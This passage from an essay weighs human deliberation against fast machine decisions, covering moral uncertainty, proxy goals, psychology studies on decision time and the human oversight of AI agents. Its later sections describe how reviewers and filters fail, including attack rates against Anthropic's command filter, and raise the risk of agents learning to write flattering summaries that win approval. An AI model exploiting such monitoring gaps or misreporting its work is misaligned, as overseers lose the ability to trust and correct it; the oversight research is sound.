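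$$\text{evict: } 0.1 \times 50 = 5 \qquad \text{let him stay: } 0.9 \times 1 = 0.9$$

She should let him stay, even though she thinks that is probably the wrong answer. A machine that contains only her favourite theory will evict him.

Cox infers that "Machines cannot make normative choices", but adds in a footnote that this may be true only if nobody asks them to. A program that contained both theories could do this sum instantly. It is harder to decide that one mistake is 50 times as bad as the other, because the theories may have no common scale, and Cox acknowledges that nobody has solved this problem. The problem is therefore an objection to machines that hide the uncertainty, but not evidence that people handle it better.

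Cox would rather ask how much to decide at once. Developers who write a rule into a conventional program decide thousands of cases together, while a judge can decide one and think again before the next. Deciding many cases at once suits driving, where nobody has time to debate and human drivers also rely on rules, such as not swerving for squirrels. It suits courts less well, because part of their job is to face hard cases. A machine can also decide less at once by asking for help. In what researchers call an assistance game, it starts out unsure what a person wants, acts cautiously and asks questions.

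Cox suggests that judges could use language models to find flaws in their reasoning and conflicts between their principles. A flattering model might make a judge overconfident, and consulting it might take more time than it saved. But a judge who used a model to check her reasoning and principles would be using a fast machine to make her own judgement more thorough.

### Three claims about machine judgement

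People arguing about a difference in kind often conflate three claims: that machines cannot judge, that they can judge but their judgement does not bind us, and that they may judge well but people lose something by not judging for themselves. If an AI advises the student to choose philosophy, one critic might say it has only calculated what good advice looks like. Another might accept the advice as sound but deny that she has to follow it. A third might expect her career to go well and still regret that she never worked out what she wanted from her life.

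| Objection | "Machines cannot judge" | "Their judgement does not bind us" | "People lose something by not judging" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human thought is physical | Fails for all possible machines, may hold for present ones | Unaffected | Unaffected |
| People often rationalise | Weaker, since people may fail the same test | Weaker, since human judgement also loses authority | Weaker, since bad judging is less of a loss |
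| Machines can search over goals | Weaker, unless judging requires having no fixed standard | Unaffected | Unaffected |
| Models weigh reasons in words | Much weaker, unless judging requires commitment | Weaker where people can check the reasons | Unaffected |

The denial that machines can judge is the most open to objection of the three. It holds up against every objection only if judgement is defined in terms of commitment or responsibility, as Smith defines it. The denial is then more about who is judging than about how good the result is.

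Whether a machine's judgement binds anyone depends on the decision. A court's ruling binds people because the law gives it authority, and a legislature could give a program similar authority. Weizenbaum would object that nobody would then be accountable for the ruling. That is a reason to withhold the authority, but it doesn't show that a machine could never have it. No legislature, however, could turn the AI's advice to the student into her own commitment. Advice that binds nobody can still be good evidence, and a doctor who ignores an accurate warning because it came from a machine may harm her patient.

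The claim that people lose something by not judging for themselves is the strongest, because it doesn't depend on machines being bad at anything. In an interview with Cherwell, Chang compares AI to well-meaning parents who choose their child's career, home and spouse. Each choice may be reasonable, but a child who always accepts their choices becomes the person the parents wanted.

But this claim covers fewer decisions than defenders of human pace might like. The student loses something if she lets an AI choose her career. A surgeon who lets a more accurate AI choose where to cut may also lose something, but the patient has no reason to accept a worse operation for the surgeon's benefit. The claim is strongest for decisions that people make about their own lives and that communities make about themselves. It gives little support for having an official rather than a machine decide about someone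 else.

### How a proxy goal changes what people want

People can also stop judging without handing any decision to a machine, because a proxy goal can gradually replace what they wanted.

Proxies go wrong even when nobody's values change. Cheng describes Chang's example of a hiring program that looks for applicants whose CVs resemble those of existing staff. The program uses resemblance as a proxy for being good at the job, so it may mark people down simply because they come from a different group. Chang argues that such proxies can't track a value across a wide range of circumstances, however well they work at first.

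Faster search widens the gap between a proxy and the real aim. Suppose applicants' ability averages 50 points, and their score is that ability plus a random error, with both following bell curves with a standard deviation of 10. If the program scores ten applicants, the winner will on average score about 72 and have an ability of about 61. If it scores 10,000, the winner will on average score about 104 and have an ability of about 77. The larger search finds a better applicant, but her score overstates her ability by 27 points instead of 11, because picking the top score from a larger pool also favours larger errors in the applicant's favour. If applicants learn to copy the CVs that win, scores may keep rising with no improvement in ability.

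In these cases the employer still wants good staff and can be disappointed. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's *Value Capture* (2024) describes what happens when the employer comes to want the score itself. Value capture starts with someone whose values are rich, subtle or still forming. Their surroundings offer a simplified version of those values, often a number, and that version comes to dominate their reasoning without their adapting it to their own situation.

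Nguyen's first example is a couple who went on holiday in Europe with one of his relatives. They wore Fitbits, which count steps, and refused to go to the opera because it wouldn't give them enough steps. Nguyen guesses that they put steps first because the count was clearer than anything else they cared about, not because they had decided that steps were worth more than art or friendship.

Larger institutions can have the same effect. Nguyen cites the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder, who studied what happened after *US News and World Report* began to rank American law schools. Before the rankings, students had to choose between schools with different missions, such as corporate law, research or serving poor communities, and this often made them think about why they wanted to be lawyers. Afterwards, most aimed for the highest-ranked school that would take them. Many schools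 dropped missions that the ranking did not count, because keeping them meant losing donations and applicants.

Rewards and penalties can explain what the schools did, but rankings can influence people without them. When the United Nations published an index of human development, it warned that the ranking greatly oversimplified the quality of life. Governments became very keen to climb it anyway, although nothing concrete depended on their position. 99% Invisible's *The Score* recounts how journal rankings took the joy out of philosophy for Nguyen himself, until he nearly left the profession.

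People can use a proxy without value capture. Someone who wants to feel healthier can count steps for three months, then ask whether she feels healthier and change the target if she doesn't. Everyone gets values from other people, which isn't wrong, but Nguyen objects to taking them ready-made and never adjusting them. He accepts that doing so has benefits, since clear, shared values are motivating and easy to explain, and many people buy a Fitbit because they want it to change their behaviour.

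Value capture can also leave people's stated values unchanged. An academic may sincerely say that she cares about truth but judge each of her articles by how often others cite it. Nguyen calls this application capture. It is harder to notice because she would still give the same answer if asked what she values.

Speed probably makes capture more likely, because people can get updates on a proxy far more often than on the thing it stands for. Suppose a housing charity uses an AI agent to handle applications. A screen shows how many cases the agent has closed and updates every hour, while a survey of whether the families still have homes arrives once a year. In 50 working weeks of 40 hours, the staff see 2,000 updates on closed cases and one on homes. They will probably start to discuss their work in terms of cases closed, even if they all know that closing a case is not the same as housing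 a family.

This is worse than the bottle factory case, because the factory's owner knew when he was bankrupt. Staff who have come to care about closures will see the number rise and think all is well, so even a long control window doesn't help them.

The charity could stop the AI from displaying the number every hour and have staff visit 20 families every few months to ask how they are living. The staff would need the freedom to drop the target if families said they were doing badly. The AI could save them time by summarising the conversations, but if it also gave each family a satisfaction score, the staff might soon be trying to raise that score instead.

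## Does more time make human decisions better?

Jonas's case for delay depends on how likely the delay is to reveal a mistake, the *q* in the engineered-mosquito example. Defenders of human pace mostly assume it is likely to. Psychologists have tested this assumption many times, usually on decisions that take seconds or minutes. There is less evidence about delays of several days, but it is more encouraging.

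### How accuracy grows with time

The standard model of a quick decision comes from research on perception. A person watches a cloud of dots, most of them moving at random, and has to say whether the rest are moving left or right. Each moment supplies a little evidence, mixed with noise. The person adds it up and answers once the total for one side reaches a threshold, *a*. Bogacz, Brown and colleagues (2006), in *The Physics of Optimal Decision Making*, explain that no other procedure reaches the same accuracy in less time on average. If the strength of the evidence (the drift) and the noise both equal 1, then

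$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-2a}} \qquad \text{mean time} = a\tanh(a)$$

| Threshold | Mean time | Accuracy | Errors | Accuracy gained per extra unit of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.76 | 88% | 1 in 8 | 50 points |
| 2 | 1.93 | 98% | 1 in 56 | 9 points |
| 3 | 2.99 | 99.8% | 1 in 404 | 1.5 points |

The return falls because each increase leaves fewer errors to remove. Raising the threshold from 1 to 2 is worthwhile if an error is at least 12 times as bad as losing a unit of time, but raising it from 2 to 3 is worthwhile only if an error is at least 68 times as bad. So under this model, it makes sense to spend longer on grave decisions and hurry the rest, which is roughly what defenders of human pace want.

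But time helps only if there is evidence to collect. If the dots all move at random, the drift is zero, and a person with a threshold of 3 takes nine units of time on average and is still right only half the time. Karşılar, Simen and colleagues (2014) point out in *Speed accuracy trade-off under response deadlines* that the best policy in that case is to guess almost at once. They also report that people in such experiments tend at first to take too long to maximize their earnings, though practice reduces this. Their caution may be sensible, since a threshold slightly too high reduces earnings less than one too low by the same amount.

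A slow decision is not necessarily a careful one, either. When some trials in an experiment are harder than others, wrong answers take longer on average than right ones, because people take more time on the hard trials and make most of their mistakes there.

The model fits ethics much less well. Nobody can check an answer about whether to break a promise the way an experimenter can check which way the dots are moving. Watching the dots for longer also provides new evidence, while someone alone with a moral problem mostly goes over the same considerations, and repeating an argument adds no support for it.

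Moral decisions also rarely have only two possible answers. In *Paradigm constraints on moral decision-making dynamics* (2023), Gautheron, Quinton and colleagues tracked people's mouse movements as they judged moral statements. Some participants could click anywhere between "strongly disagree" and "strongly agree", while others had to choose one of the two. The results suggest that the forced choice affected the decision early on, so experiments that offer only "yes" and "no" may distort what they measure.

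### Moral judgement against the clock

The psychologist Joshua Greene proposed that people react quickly and emotionally against harming someone, but use slower, more calculating reasoning to count the lives saved. If he is right, people in a hurry should be less willing to sacrifice one person to save several.

*Time and moral judgment* (Suter and Hertwig, 2011) tested whether time to think changes moral decisions, using 67 psychology students in Basel. After reading each of ten dilemmas, the students either had at most eight seconds to answer or had to think for three minutes first. In some dilemmas, saving several people meant using force on an innocent one, such as throwing a passenger out of an overcrowded lifeboat. Students said no to this in 52% of the hurried answers and 31% of the slow ones. Time made no clear difference in the other dilemmas. In a second experiment, 80 students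 were told either to answer intuitively, which took them about four seconds, or to take as long as they liked, which took about 12. The gap was similar, with "no" making up 50% of the intuitive answers and 32% of the slower ones.

A much larger study, *Intuition and Moral Decision-Making* (Tinghög, Andersson and colleagues, 2016), found no such pattern. It gave four dilemmas to 1,102 people in Sweden, Austria and the United States. Half had to answer within 35 seconds, and the other half had to wait 35 seconds before answering. Overall, people approved of the sacrifice 48.6% of the time under pressure and 45.3% after the delay, a difference that could be due to chance. When the only way to stop a runaway trolley was to push a man off a footbridge, 25% of the hurried group approved, compared with 15% of the group that waited. This is the opposite of what Greene's theory predicts.

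A weaker deadline probably doesn't explain why the studies disagree. Suter and Hertwig's students had already spent about 27 seconds reading before their eight-second limit began, so they had about as long in total as the participants in the other study. The study with the larger sample deserves more weight.

*Fickle Judgments in Moral Dilemmas* also contradicts Greene. In that study, 53% of people's first judgements favoured the greater good, but this fell to 44% after they had thought about it and 37% after a group discussion. Answering the same questions repeatedly may partly explain the fall. In *Daytime REM sleep affects emotional experience but not decision choices*, people also found sacrifices for the greater good less acceptable in a second session, whichever group they were in.

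None of these studies can show whether time improved anyone's judgement, because that would require an independent idea of the right answer. If three minutes' thought makes a student more willing to throw a man out of a lifeboat, a utilitarian may think the student's judgement has improved, while someone who believes in absolute rights will think it has got worse.

Tinghög and colleagues also asked one question that had a right answer. In a separate session, people imagined drawing a jellybean from one of two bowls and winning money if it was coloured. One bowl held 100 jellybeans, 9% of them coloured, and the other held ten, 10% of them coloured. The small bowl offered better odds, but the large one held more coloured jellybeans. With seven seconds to answer, 34% of people chose the large bowl. When they had to wait 20 seconds, 18% did. Time pressure had a substantial effect on this simple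 problem about odds, though its effects on moral judgements were small and inconsistent.

### First answers and second thoughts

Bago and De Neys (2018), in *The intuitive greater good*, studied deliberation by asking people the same moral dilemmas twice. People first answered under time pressure while holding something in memory, then thought for as long as they wanted and answered again. In four studies, more than 70% of the people who favoured the greater good in their second answer had already done so in their first. In *Intuition Rather Than Deliberation Determines Selfish and Prosocial Choices*, Bago, Bonnefon and De Neys found a similar pattern in seven studies of games played for money, where both selfish and generous players had usually made their choice at once.

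The method may exaggerate how little people change their answers. *The dual-process approach to human sociality* (2019) notes that people may be reluctant to abandon an answer they have just given, and suggests adding a control group that answers only once, after thinking. Even if the results hold up, people's first answers may already have reflected what they cared about, or people may have used the extra time to find reasons for their first answers.

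### Does thinking make people selfish?

In 2012 David Rand, Joshua Greene and Martin Nowak reported a result that challenges the idea that people decide better with more time. Four strangers each received some money and chose how much to put into a common pot, which the experimenters doubled and shared equally. Each player got back only half of what they put in, so they did better individually by keeping the money. People who had to decide within ten seconds contributed more than people who had to wait. As Tinghög and colleagues summarise Rand's explanation, cooperation usually benefits people in everyday life and so becomes a habit, while reflection lets them notice when it doesn't.

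In 2017, Samantha Bouwmeester and colleagues published 21 new attempts to replicate the finding that people give more when hurried. Across all participants, the hurried group contributed 0.37 percentage points less than the others, which is practically no difference. But about two thirds of the hurried group had missed the deadline. When the researchers excluded everyone who broke the time limits, as the original analysis had, the hurried group appeared to give about ten percentage points more.

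Suppose, for example, that half of 100 people would give everything and half would give nothing, however long they had. Thirty of the givers and 15 of the others answer within ten seconds. If the researcher discards everyone who took longer, 67% of the hurried group are givers, compared with 50% of a similar group that waited. Discarding the late answers makes time pressure appear to increase generosity, even though it changed nobody's decision.

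Comparing people who happen to decide quickly with people who decide slowly can also mislead researchers. *Cognitive Noise and Altruistic Preferences* (2024) found that decisions took longest where its model predicted that people would be nearly indifferent between the options. A choice may therefore be slow only because the person found the options almost equally appealing.

Tinghög and colleagues also asked their participants whether they would keep a small sum or give it to charity. They gave the money away 44% of the time under time pressure and 46% after a delay. This gives little reason to think that a pause makes people either more selfish or more generous.

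### Thinking about something else

People often advise putting a hard problem aside and coming back to it. The psychologist Ap Dijksterhuis went further and argued that for complicated choices, such as which car to buy, people decide better after being distracted than after deliberating, because the mind keeps working on the problem unconsciously.

Suter and Hertwig distracted another 34 students for three minutes and then asked for intuitive answers to the dilemmas. In lifeboat-type cases, 31% of these answers were "no", the same as among students who had spent three minutes thinking. Perhaps the first emotional reaction had faded by itself. But the group was small, and the larger study casts doubt on the effect of time that this fading was supposed to explain.

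In 2015, Mark Nieuwenstein and colleagues tested whether people make better decisions after distraction than after deliberation. Distraction gave no advantage among their 399 participants, even under conditions that should have favoured it. They also combined the results of earlier experiments and found that the reported advantages came from studies too small to be reliable. These findings are evidence against preferring distraction to deliberation, but they don't show that deliberation is better than an immediate choice.

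### Waiting a few days for a handgun

Participants in laboratory studies of hypothetical dilemmas, such as the footbridge version of the trolley problem, are not really angry at anyone in the scenario. If delay improves decisions mainly by letting strong feelings pass, these experiments will probably miss the effect.

Some American states make people wait several days between buying a handgun and collecting it. In a 2017 paper, Michael Luca, Deepak Malhotra and Christopher Poliquin used every change in these laws since 1970 to estimate the effect of the wait. They found that it reduced gun homicides by about 17% and gun suicides by 7–11% depending on the statistical method.

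States that adopt waiting periods may differ from others in ways that also affect violence. The researchers so looked separately at a 1993 federal law that temporarily imposed a wait on states that had none, and again found fewer homicides. That law also introduced background checks, so the effect of the wait is hard to isolate completely, but the two analyses together make a good case that the delay itself saves lives.

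The law doesn't require buyers to weigh reasons or consult anyone during the waiting period, and most presumably collect the gun as planned. The wait matters for the few who wanted a gun because of a quarrel or a moment of despair and no longer want to use it by the time they get it. It can also harm some buyers, such as a woman whose former partner is threatening her. The estimates cover total deaths, so they can show an overall benefit even if the delay leaves some buyers worse off.

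### A weekend of argument

In a deliberative poll, a method developed by the political scientist James Fishkin, a random sample of citizens fills in a questionnaire, reads balanced briefing material, discusses it in moderated small groups, questions experts and then fills in the questionnaire again. In 2019, more than 500 American voters did this over a long weekend near Dallas. Republicans' support for making undocumented immigrants go home before they could apply to live and work legally in the country fell from 79% to 40%. Democrats' support for giving every newborn a government savings bond fell from 62% to 21%.

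A control group answered the same questions without attending, and its views changed much less. Its members had just as many days to reconsider, but they lacked the reading, the experts and the contact with people who disagreed with them.

The effects of information and conversation are hard to separate. Robert Goodin and Simon Niemeyer followed a citizens' jury in Queensland that had to decide the future of a road through a rainforest. The jurors changed their minds mostly while learning about the issue, before formal discussion began. This was one small jury, but the result suggests that a good part of the benefit may come from facts people could read alone.

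As with the lifeboat, a change of mind isn't necessarily an improvement. Whoever writes the briefing material has a lot of influence, and a confident speaker can sway a group. Still, people who have heard the best objections to their view are in a better position to judge it. Deliberative polls therefore support the case for human pace better than experiments in which someone decides alone with a countdown.

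### When the machine makes people wait

Designers of AI systems could try to encourage reflection by delaying their responses. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026) tested how people respond to such a delay. They had 240 American adults use a chatbot either to create something, such as a slogan, or to get advice, for example about a friend's career change. The chatbot began its answers after two, nine or 20 seconds. Everyone used the same model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, so a longer wait did not mean it had done more work.

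People nevertheless rated the slower answers as more thoughtful. On a scale from 1 to 7, the average rating was 5.76 after two seconds, 6.09 after nine and 6.11 after 20. Ratings of usefulness rose from 6.19 at two seconds to 6.44 at nine. These differences are small, and people did not report trusting the slower answers more.

The delay had little effect on what people did. They sent about as many prompts whether they waited two seconds or 20. Of the 140 who noticed a delay, 43 took it as a sign that the AI was thinking or processing, but only five said they used the time themselves, to plan their next question or reread the instructions. Tan and colleagues cite other work in which well-designed pauses helped people tell good advice from bad, so a delay may need to come with something for the user to do.

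People can also trust a machine less when it responds slowly. *Slow response times undermine trust in algorithmic (but not human) predictions* (Efendić, van de Calseyde and Evans, 2020) reports seven studies in which 1,928 people judged forecasts, such as how well an applicant would do at university. They thought a human's forecast was more accurate if it came after a long pause, but an algorithm's was less accurate. The researchers suggest that people expect forecasting to be hard for humans and easy for algorithms, so they see delay as a sign of effort only in humans. Chatbots may benefit from delay because giving advice seems harder than calculating a forecast.

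In *Why Faster AI Isn't Always Better*, NYU Tandon, the engineering school where some of the chatbot researchers work, warns that people might trust a slow system too much. A company could exploit this by adding a pause just to make its product seem careful.

People also mistake time spent for quality when they judge one another's work. Efendić and colleagues describe an experiment in which people rated a painting more highly when they believed it had taken the artist 18 hours instead of four. An agency that takes three weeks to refuse a housing claim may likewise seem to have considered it thoroughly, even if nobody looked at the file for 20 of those days.

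### What has to happen during the wait

The evidence for delay is strongest when the extra time brings new information, other people's objections or a calmer mood. Suppose a surgeon thinks a patient with a badly infected foot needs an amputation, and waiting until tomorrow would raise the risk of death from 2% to 3%. If the hospital can do a scan overnight that has a 20% chance of showing the foot can be saved, then for every 100 such patients, waiting saves 20 feet and leads to one extra death. Some patients would accept that risk and others wouldn't. If there is no scan and nothing else changes overnight, waiting still leads to the extra death but saves no feet.

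A second surgeon could provide some of the information that the scan would. Her opinion is more useful if she examines the foot before hearing her colleague's, since she may otherwise just look for reasons to agree with it. The patient may also need time because he learned an hour ago that he could lose his foot, and he may refuse an operation tonight that he would accept in the morning.

AI could shorten some of this wait. If it can read a scan in seconds and a surgeon elsewhere can give an opinion within the hour, the hospital no longer needs the night to gather information. But the patient's shock will not pass any faster. If he is too distressed to decide, waiting may be worth some extra risk, but if he is calm and understands the choice, waiting until morning only gives the infection longer to spread.

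## Can a slow person supervise a fast system?

Someone supervising software agents may face a new decision every few seconds. Suppose a company runs 50 agents, and each takes 12 consequential actions an hour, such as refunding a customer or changing a server's settings. That makes 600 actions an hour. If reviewing each one properly takes three minutes, the company needs 30 reviewers working without a break. A single reviewer would have six seconds for each action.

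The company could install a filter, a program that lets most actions through and sends the suspicious ones to a person. If the filter passes on 2% of actions, the reviewer gets 12 an hour and needs 36 minutes for them. But he never sees the other 588, so safety now depends on what the filter misses. If the filter passes on a share *f* of the harmful actions, and the reviewer stops a share *c* of those, together they stop

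$$f \times c$$

of the total. Suppose three of the 600 actions are harmful and *f* is 90%. Even a reviewer who never makes a mistake would let 0.3 harmful actions through every hour, or 12 in a 40-hour week.

A more cautious filter could result in fewer harmful actions being stopped. Suppose it sends the reviewer 120 actions an hour, including 99% of the harmful ones, so he has 30 seconds for each action. If that lowers *c* from 90% to 40%, the share of harmful actions stopped falls from 81% to about 40%. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) similarly concludes that sending too much to reviewers who tire can reduce safety.

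This arithmetic treats *c* as if it depended only on time. In practice, people also miss errors when they have plenty of time.

### Why people review badly

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the ironies of automation. As a machine takes over more of a job, the person supervising it gets less practice and knows less about what is going on, so they are less prepared to step in when it matters most. An engineer who restarts a company's servers every week knows which ones depend on which. After a year of watching an agent do it, she has forgotten some of this, and she has to step in only when something unusual has gone wrong.

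Companies and governments often require a human overseer. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that AI agents make Bainbridge's problem worse because "oversight degrades the overseer". The paper attributes this partly to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion despite evidence against it. People are also more likely to agree with a machine if they see its answer before forming their own. Users who have to approve one request after another also develop approval fatigue and stop paying attention to what they are approving.

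Some good evidence for loss of skill comes from medicine. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors in Poland who had started using AI to help them find growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without AI, the doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of patients before AI was introduced and 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so differences between the patients may explain part of the fall. The doctors also used AI as an aid, and supervising an agent might affect people differently.

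Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, tested supervision directly. They asked 36 people who knew Python to complete six small programming tasks with an AI coding agent and to decide when each program was ready. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks didn't detect. The participants knew that these checks covered only basic functions, but they caught just 28 of the 71 defects. In 79% of the cases where they missed one, they rated their confidence in the program at four or five out of five.

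People spent 10.8 minutes on average on the tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 on those where they missed it. Some of the extra minutes probably went into fixing the code, so the difference doesn't prove that more time would have helped those who missed it. But those who caught the defect also spent a larger share of their time not typing, 62% against 43%, which suggests they were reading or thinking. An employer who judged reviewers by how busy they looked could easily reward those who missed more defects.

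In two other tasks the checks failed visibly, which might have taught people to be careful. When the task that followed had a hidden defect, people caught it 12 times out of 24. When they first did one task in which the agent made no mistake, they caught the next hidden defect only once in 11 attempts. These numbers are small. Some defects were also much harder to find than others, but the difference remained after Dissanayake and colleagues adjusted for difficulty. If the result holds up, seeing the agent succeed once is enough to make people less careful.

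Advanced programmers caught 57% of the hidden defects and beginners caught 17%, while experience with AI agents made no clear difference. This makes the loss of skill more worrying, because a company that lets agents do all its programming may eventually have nobody who can check the agents' work.

### Cognitive surrender

People also accept wrong answers to questions they could work out for themselves. If a notebook and a pen cost £11 together, and the notebook costs £10 more than the pen, many people first think the pen costs £1, but it costs 50p. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) used questions of this type in three experiments with 1,372 people, who could consult an AI that was sometimes wrong. They call adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny, so that it overrides both intuition and careful thought, "cognitive surrender".

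Orland (2026) reports in *“Cognitive surrender” leads AI users to abandon logical thinking, research finds* that people accepted the AI's faulty reasoning 73.2% of the time and overruled it 19.7% of the time. The Next Web's *Wharton researchers coined ‘cognitive surrender’* reports instead that they accepted 80% of wrong answers and 93% of correct ones. The two reports' figures may cover different trials. Someone who checked nothing would accept right and wrong answers equally often, so the gap of 13 percentage points between 80% and 93% suggests that people did some checking, but not much.

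Shaw and Nave put people under time pressure in one experiment and paid them for correct answers in another. Both changes affected overall accuracy, but a faulty AI lowered it in every condition. People who trusted AI more, or who scored lower on fluid intelligence or enjoyment of hard thinking, deferred to it more. The tasks were puzzles with little at stake, and it can be sensible to rely on a tool that is usually right. Still, the results suggest that more time won't much help a reviewer who has already accepted the AI's answer.

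### What users approve

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can ask its user for permission before it runs a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. The approval rate alone doesn't prove that users are careless, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of the requests if that share of the commands were safe.

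Anthropic therefore ran a test with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on code in an environment set up for the study. In each session, Anthropic replaced one ordinary request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% once they had seen 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automatic filter blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

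The filter missed 116 commands, and people caught six of those. If a person had reviewed everything the filter allowed, the share blocked would have risen only from 89% to 89.6%. If the filter had instead flagged commands for a person to decide on, and that person had judged as the testers did, the two together would have stopped only 137 commands, or 13%. The real figure would probably be higher, because people would presumably look harder at a specific warning than at an ordinary request. But a company that lets reviewers overrule a good filter should find out whether they improve the results or make them worse.

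Anthropic published these results to justify replacing most approvals with the filter, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have cared less about damage. The article doesn't give the test's false alarm rate, which matters because a filter that blocked everything would have caught all 1,053 commands. But 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission requests, and for those users the realistic alternative to a filter may be no review.

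*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* notes that the AI company Perplexity also considers approval fatigue a core vulnerability. It adds that, in Anthropic's data, experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt the agent more often. They seem to be moving from a role in the loop to one on the loop, which may be a better use of their attention. But this works only if they notice a problem and stop the agent within the control window.

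Anthropic's filter is an AI system, and AI reviewers can fail. Apollo Research, a company that tests AI safety, attacked the filter with synthetic examples, and Anthropic used some of them to strengthen it. This reduced the share of attacks the filter missed from 12% to 7%. A second reviewer with the same miss rate would cut that share to about 0.5% if the two failed independently, but it would not help if both missed the same attacks.

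### Plans and pauses

Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans the agent shows them for a whole task, compared with 3% of its requests to run a single command. One likely reason is that users can tell from a plan whether the agent is trying to do what they wanted, but may not know whether an individual command is safe.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, had 48 people supervise agents on live websites in four ways. Agents took fewer problematic actions when supervision was based on plans, but this did not help people as much to stop such actions once they were visible. People's success also depended on whether they could recognise when a risky moment needed their judgement.

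Approving a plan can also create false confidence. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed experienced developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* and found that they oversaw agents in four ways: setting limits beforehand, planning with the agent, watching it work and reviewing the result. Mitchell and colleagues report that these developers tended to treat the plan as a reliable guide to what the agent would do, and to assume that code was correct if it passed its tests. The participants who missed the hidden defects could have made the same assumption.

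Another approach is to make the agent stop at planned points. *Deliberate Pacing for Human Oversight in Agentic Software Development* (Reichel, Baldassarre and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes speed, the amount of software produced in a given time, from pace, how that speed is distributed over time. An agent could work very fast and still wait before a decision that much of its later work depends on.

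Suppose an agent writing a payroll program has to choose a database. If it builds 30 other parts around its choice before a reviewer finds that the database can't keep the records the company needs, she has to accept a bad design or start again. If the agent asks her before comparing any databases, she can only guess. The best time to ask is after the agent has compared the databases but before it builds on one. Reichel and colleagues base their proposal on 20 academic and other sources about why people slow down software development, and have not yet tested it.

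Pauses can also save time, because an early mistake can spoil everything that follows. Changkun (2026) describes a study in which pausing midway through a task reduced completion time by about 14%, and 81% of participants preferred it. A simple model shows when to expect this. Suppose a task has *N* steps, each takes *s* minutes and each has a probability *p* of going wrong. The agent pauses after every *k* steps for a review of *c* minutes, and if the reviewer finds a mistake, the agent repeats the steps since the last pause. The expected time is

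$$\frac{N}{k} \times \frac{ks + c}{(1-p)^k}$$

The table gives the results in minutes for 20 steps, a 5% chance of error at each step and reviews of three minutes.

| Pause after every | Total time at one minute per step | Total time at one second per step | Reviewer's time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step | 84 | 64 | 63 |
| 5 steps | 41 | 16 | 16 |
| 10 steps | 43 | 11 | 10 |
| 20 steps (only at the end) | 64 | 9 | 8 |

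With the slower agent, pausing every five steps saves 23 minutes compared with a single review at the end, but takes about twice as much of the reviewer's time. With the faster agent, a single review at the end is quickest because repeating the work takes almost no time. There is therefore less reason to pause a faster agent to save time, but just as much reason to pause it before a step that nobody can undo, such as an order that the hospital's purchasing agent couldn't cancel.

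The model overstates how well late reviews work, because it assumes that a reviewer can check 20 steps as quickly as five and never misses a mistake.

### Keeping reviewers alert

Mitchell and colleagues recommend that reviewers sometimes write down their own decision before they see the machine's. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested this and similar methods in 2021 and found that the methods made people less likely to follow an AI's wrong advice. But people gave the lowest ratings to the methods that helped most, so a company that sells AI agents has a commercial reason to leave them out.

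Employers can also plant known errors in an agent's work, as airports do when they show security staff X-ray images of bags containing fake weapons. If a reviewer sees a harmful action only once a month, it is hard to tell whether he is still paying attention. If his employer plants 20 fake ones a week and he catches eight, it knows he is catching about 40% and can give him a break or fewer cases. Mitchell and colleagues warn that this is a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers could use the data to judge staff performance instead of improving oversight.

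Protecting people's skills takes longer than protecting their attention. An engineer could restart the servers herself one day a week, and a doctor could do some examinations without AI. Each time, the employer gives up whatever the AI would have saved. Such practice is easy to cut when competitors don't do it, and the harm from cutting it may not appear for years.

Showing reviewers more of an agent's reasoning takes fewer resources, but they may not read it. Several of the software practitioners interviewed in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) skip it because it takes too long to read or contains too much information. One said that following it closely would turn them from someone who benefits from AI into "more of a maintainer of AI".

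Poor review could also make the agents worse. Developers often train and evaluate AI systems on user approval of their results. If tired users approve confident summaries that are easy to skim, the agents may learn to write such summaries whether or not the work behind them is good. Approval would then be another proxy goal. Mitchell and colleagues present this as a risk and don't claim to have measured it.

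They also consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, just as they learned how far to trust search engines. They reply that a search engine returns a document for someone to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that someone has to authorise as they happen. The coding experiment gives some support to both sides. Frequent users of AI agents were no better at finding defects, but people caught 28% of hidden defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing how their first programs had done. Some of that improvement may come from practice, but the result suggests that reviewers can learn if they find out what they missed, which most users who unknowingly approve a bad command do not.

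Human involvement can still help. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, cite studies of several systems in which people and agents working together did better than agents alone. People can supply things an agent lacks, such as knowledge of what they want. They do much worse when their only task is to find a rare mistake in work that looks finished.

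### Output that a machine can check

For some work, a program can do nearly all the checking. The classification of finite simple groups lists the basic building blocks of finite groups, which mathematicians use to describe symmetry. Its original proof takes up about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by around 100 mathematicians. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's staff directed dozens of AI agents, which produced a version of the proof in the proof-checking language Lean in 24 days. That version has about 43.1 million lines of code. Someone who read one line a second for 40 hours a week would need about six years to read it.

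People don't have to check every step of a proof themselves. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, explains that Lean's kernel, the core program that verifies proofs, checked every logical step. The work also exposed a problem in one of the published arguments, so the new proof uses a different argument there. The kernel's checking doesn't get worse after 50 requests, and a fluent explanation can't make it accept a step that doesn't follow.

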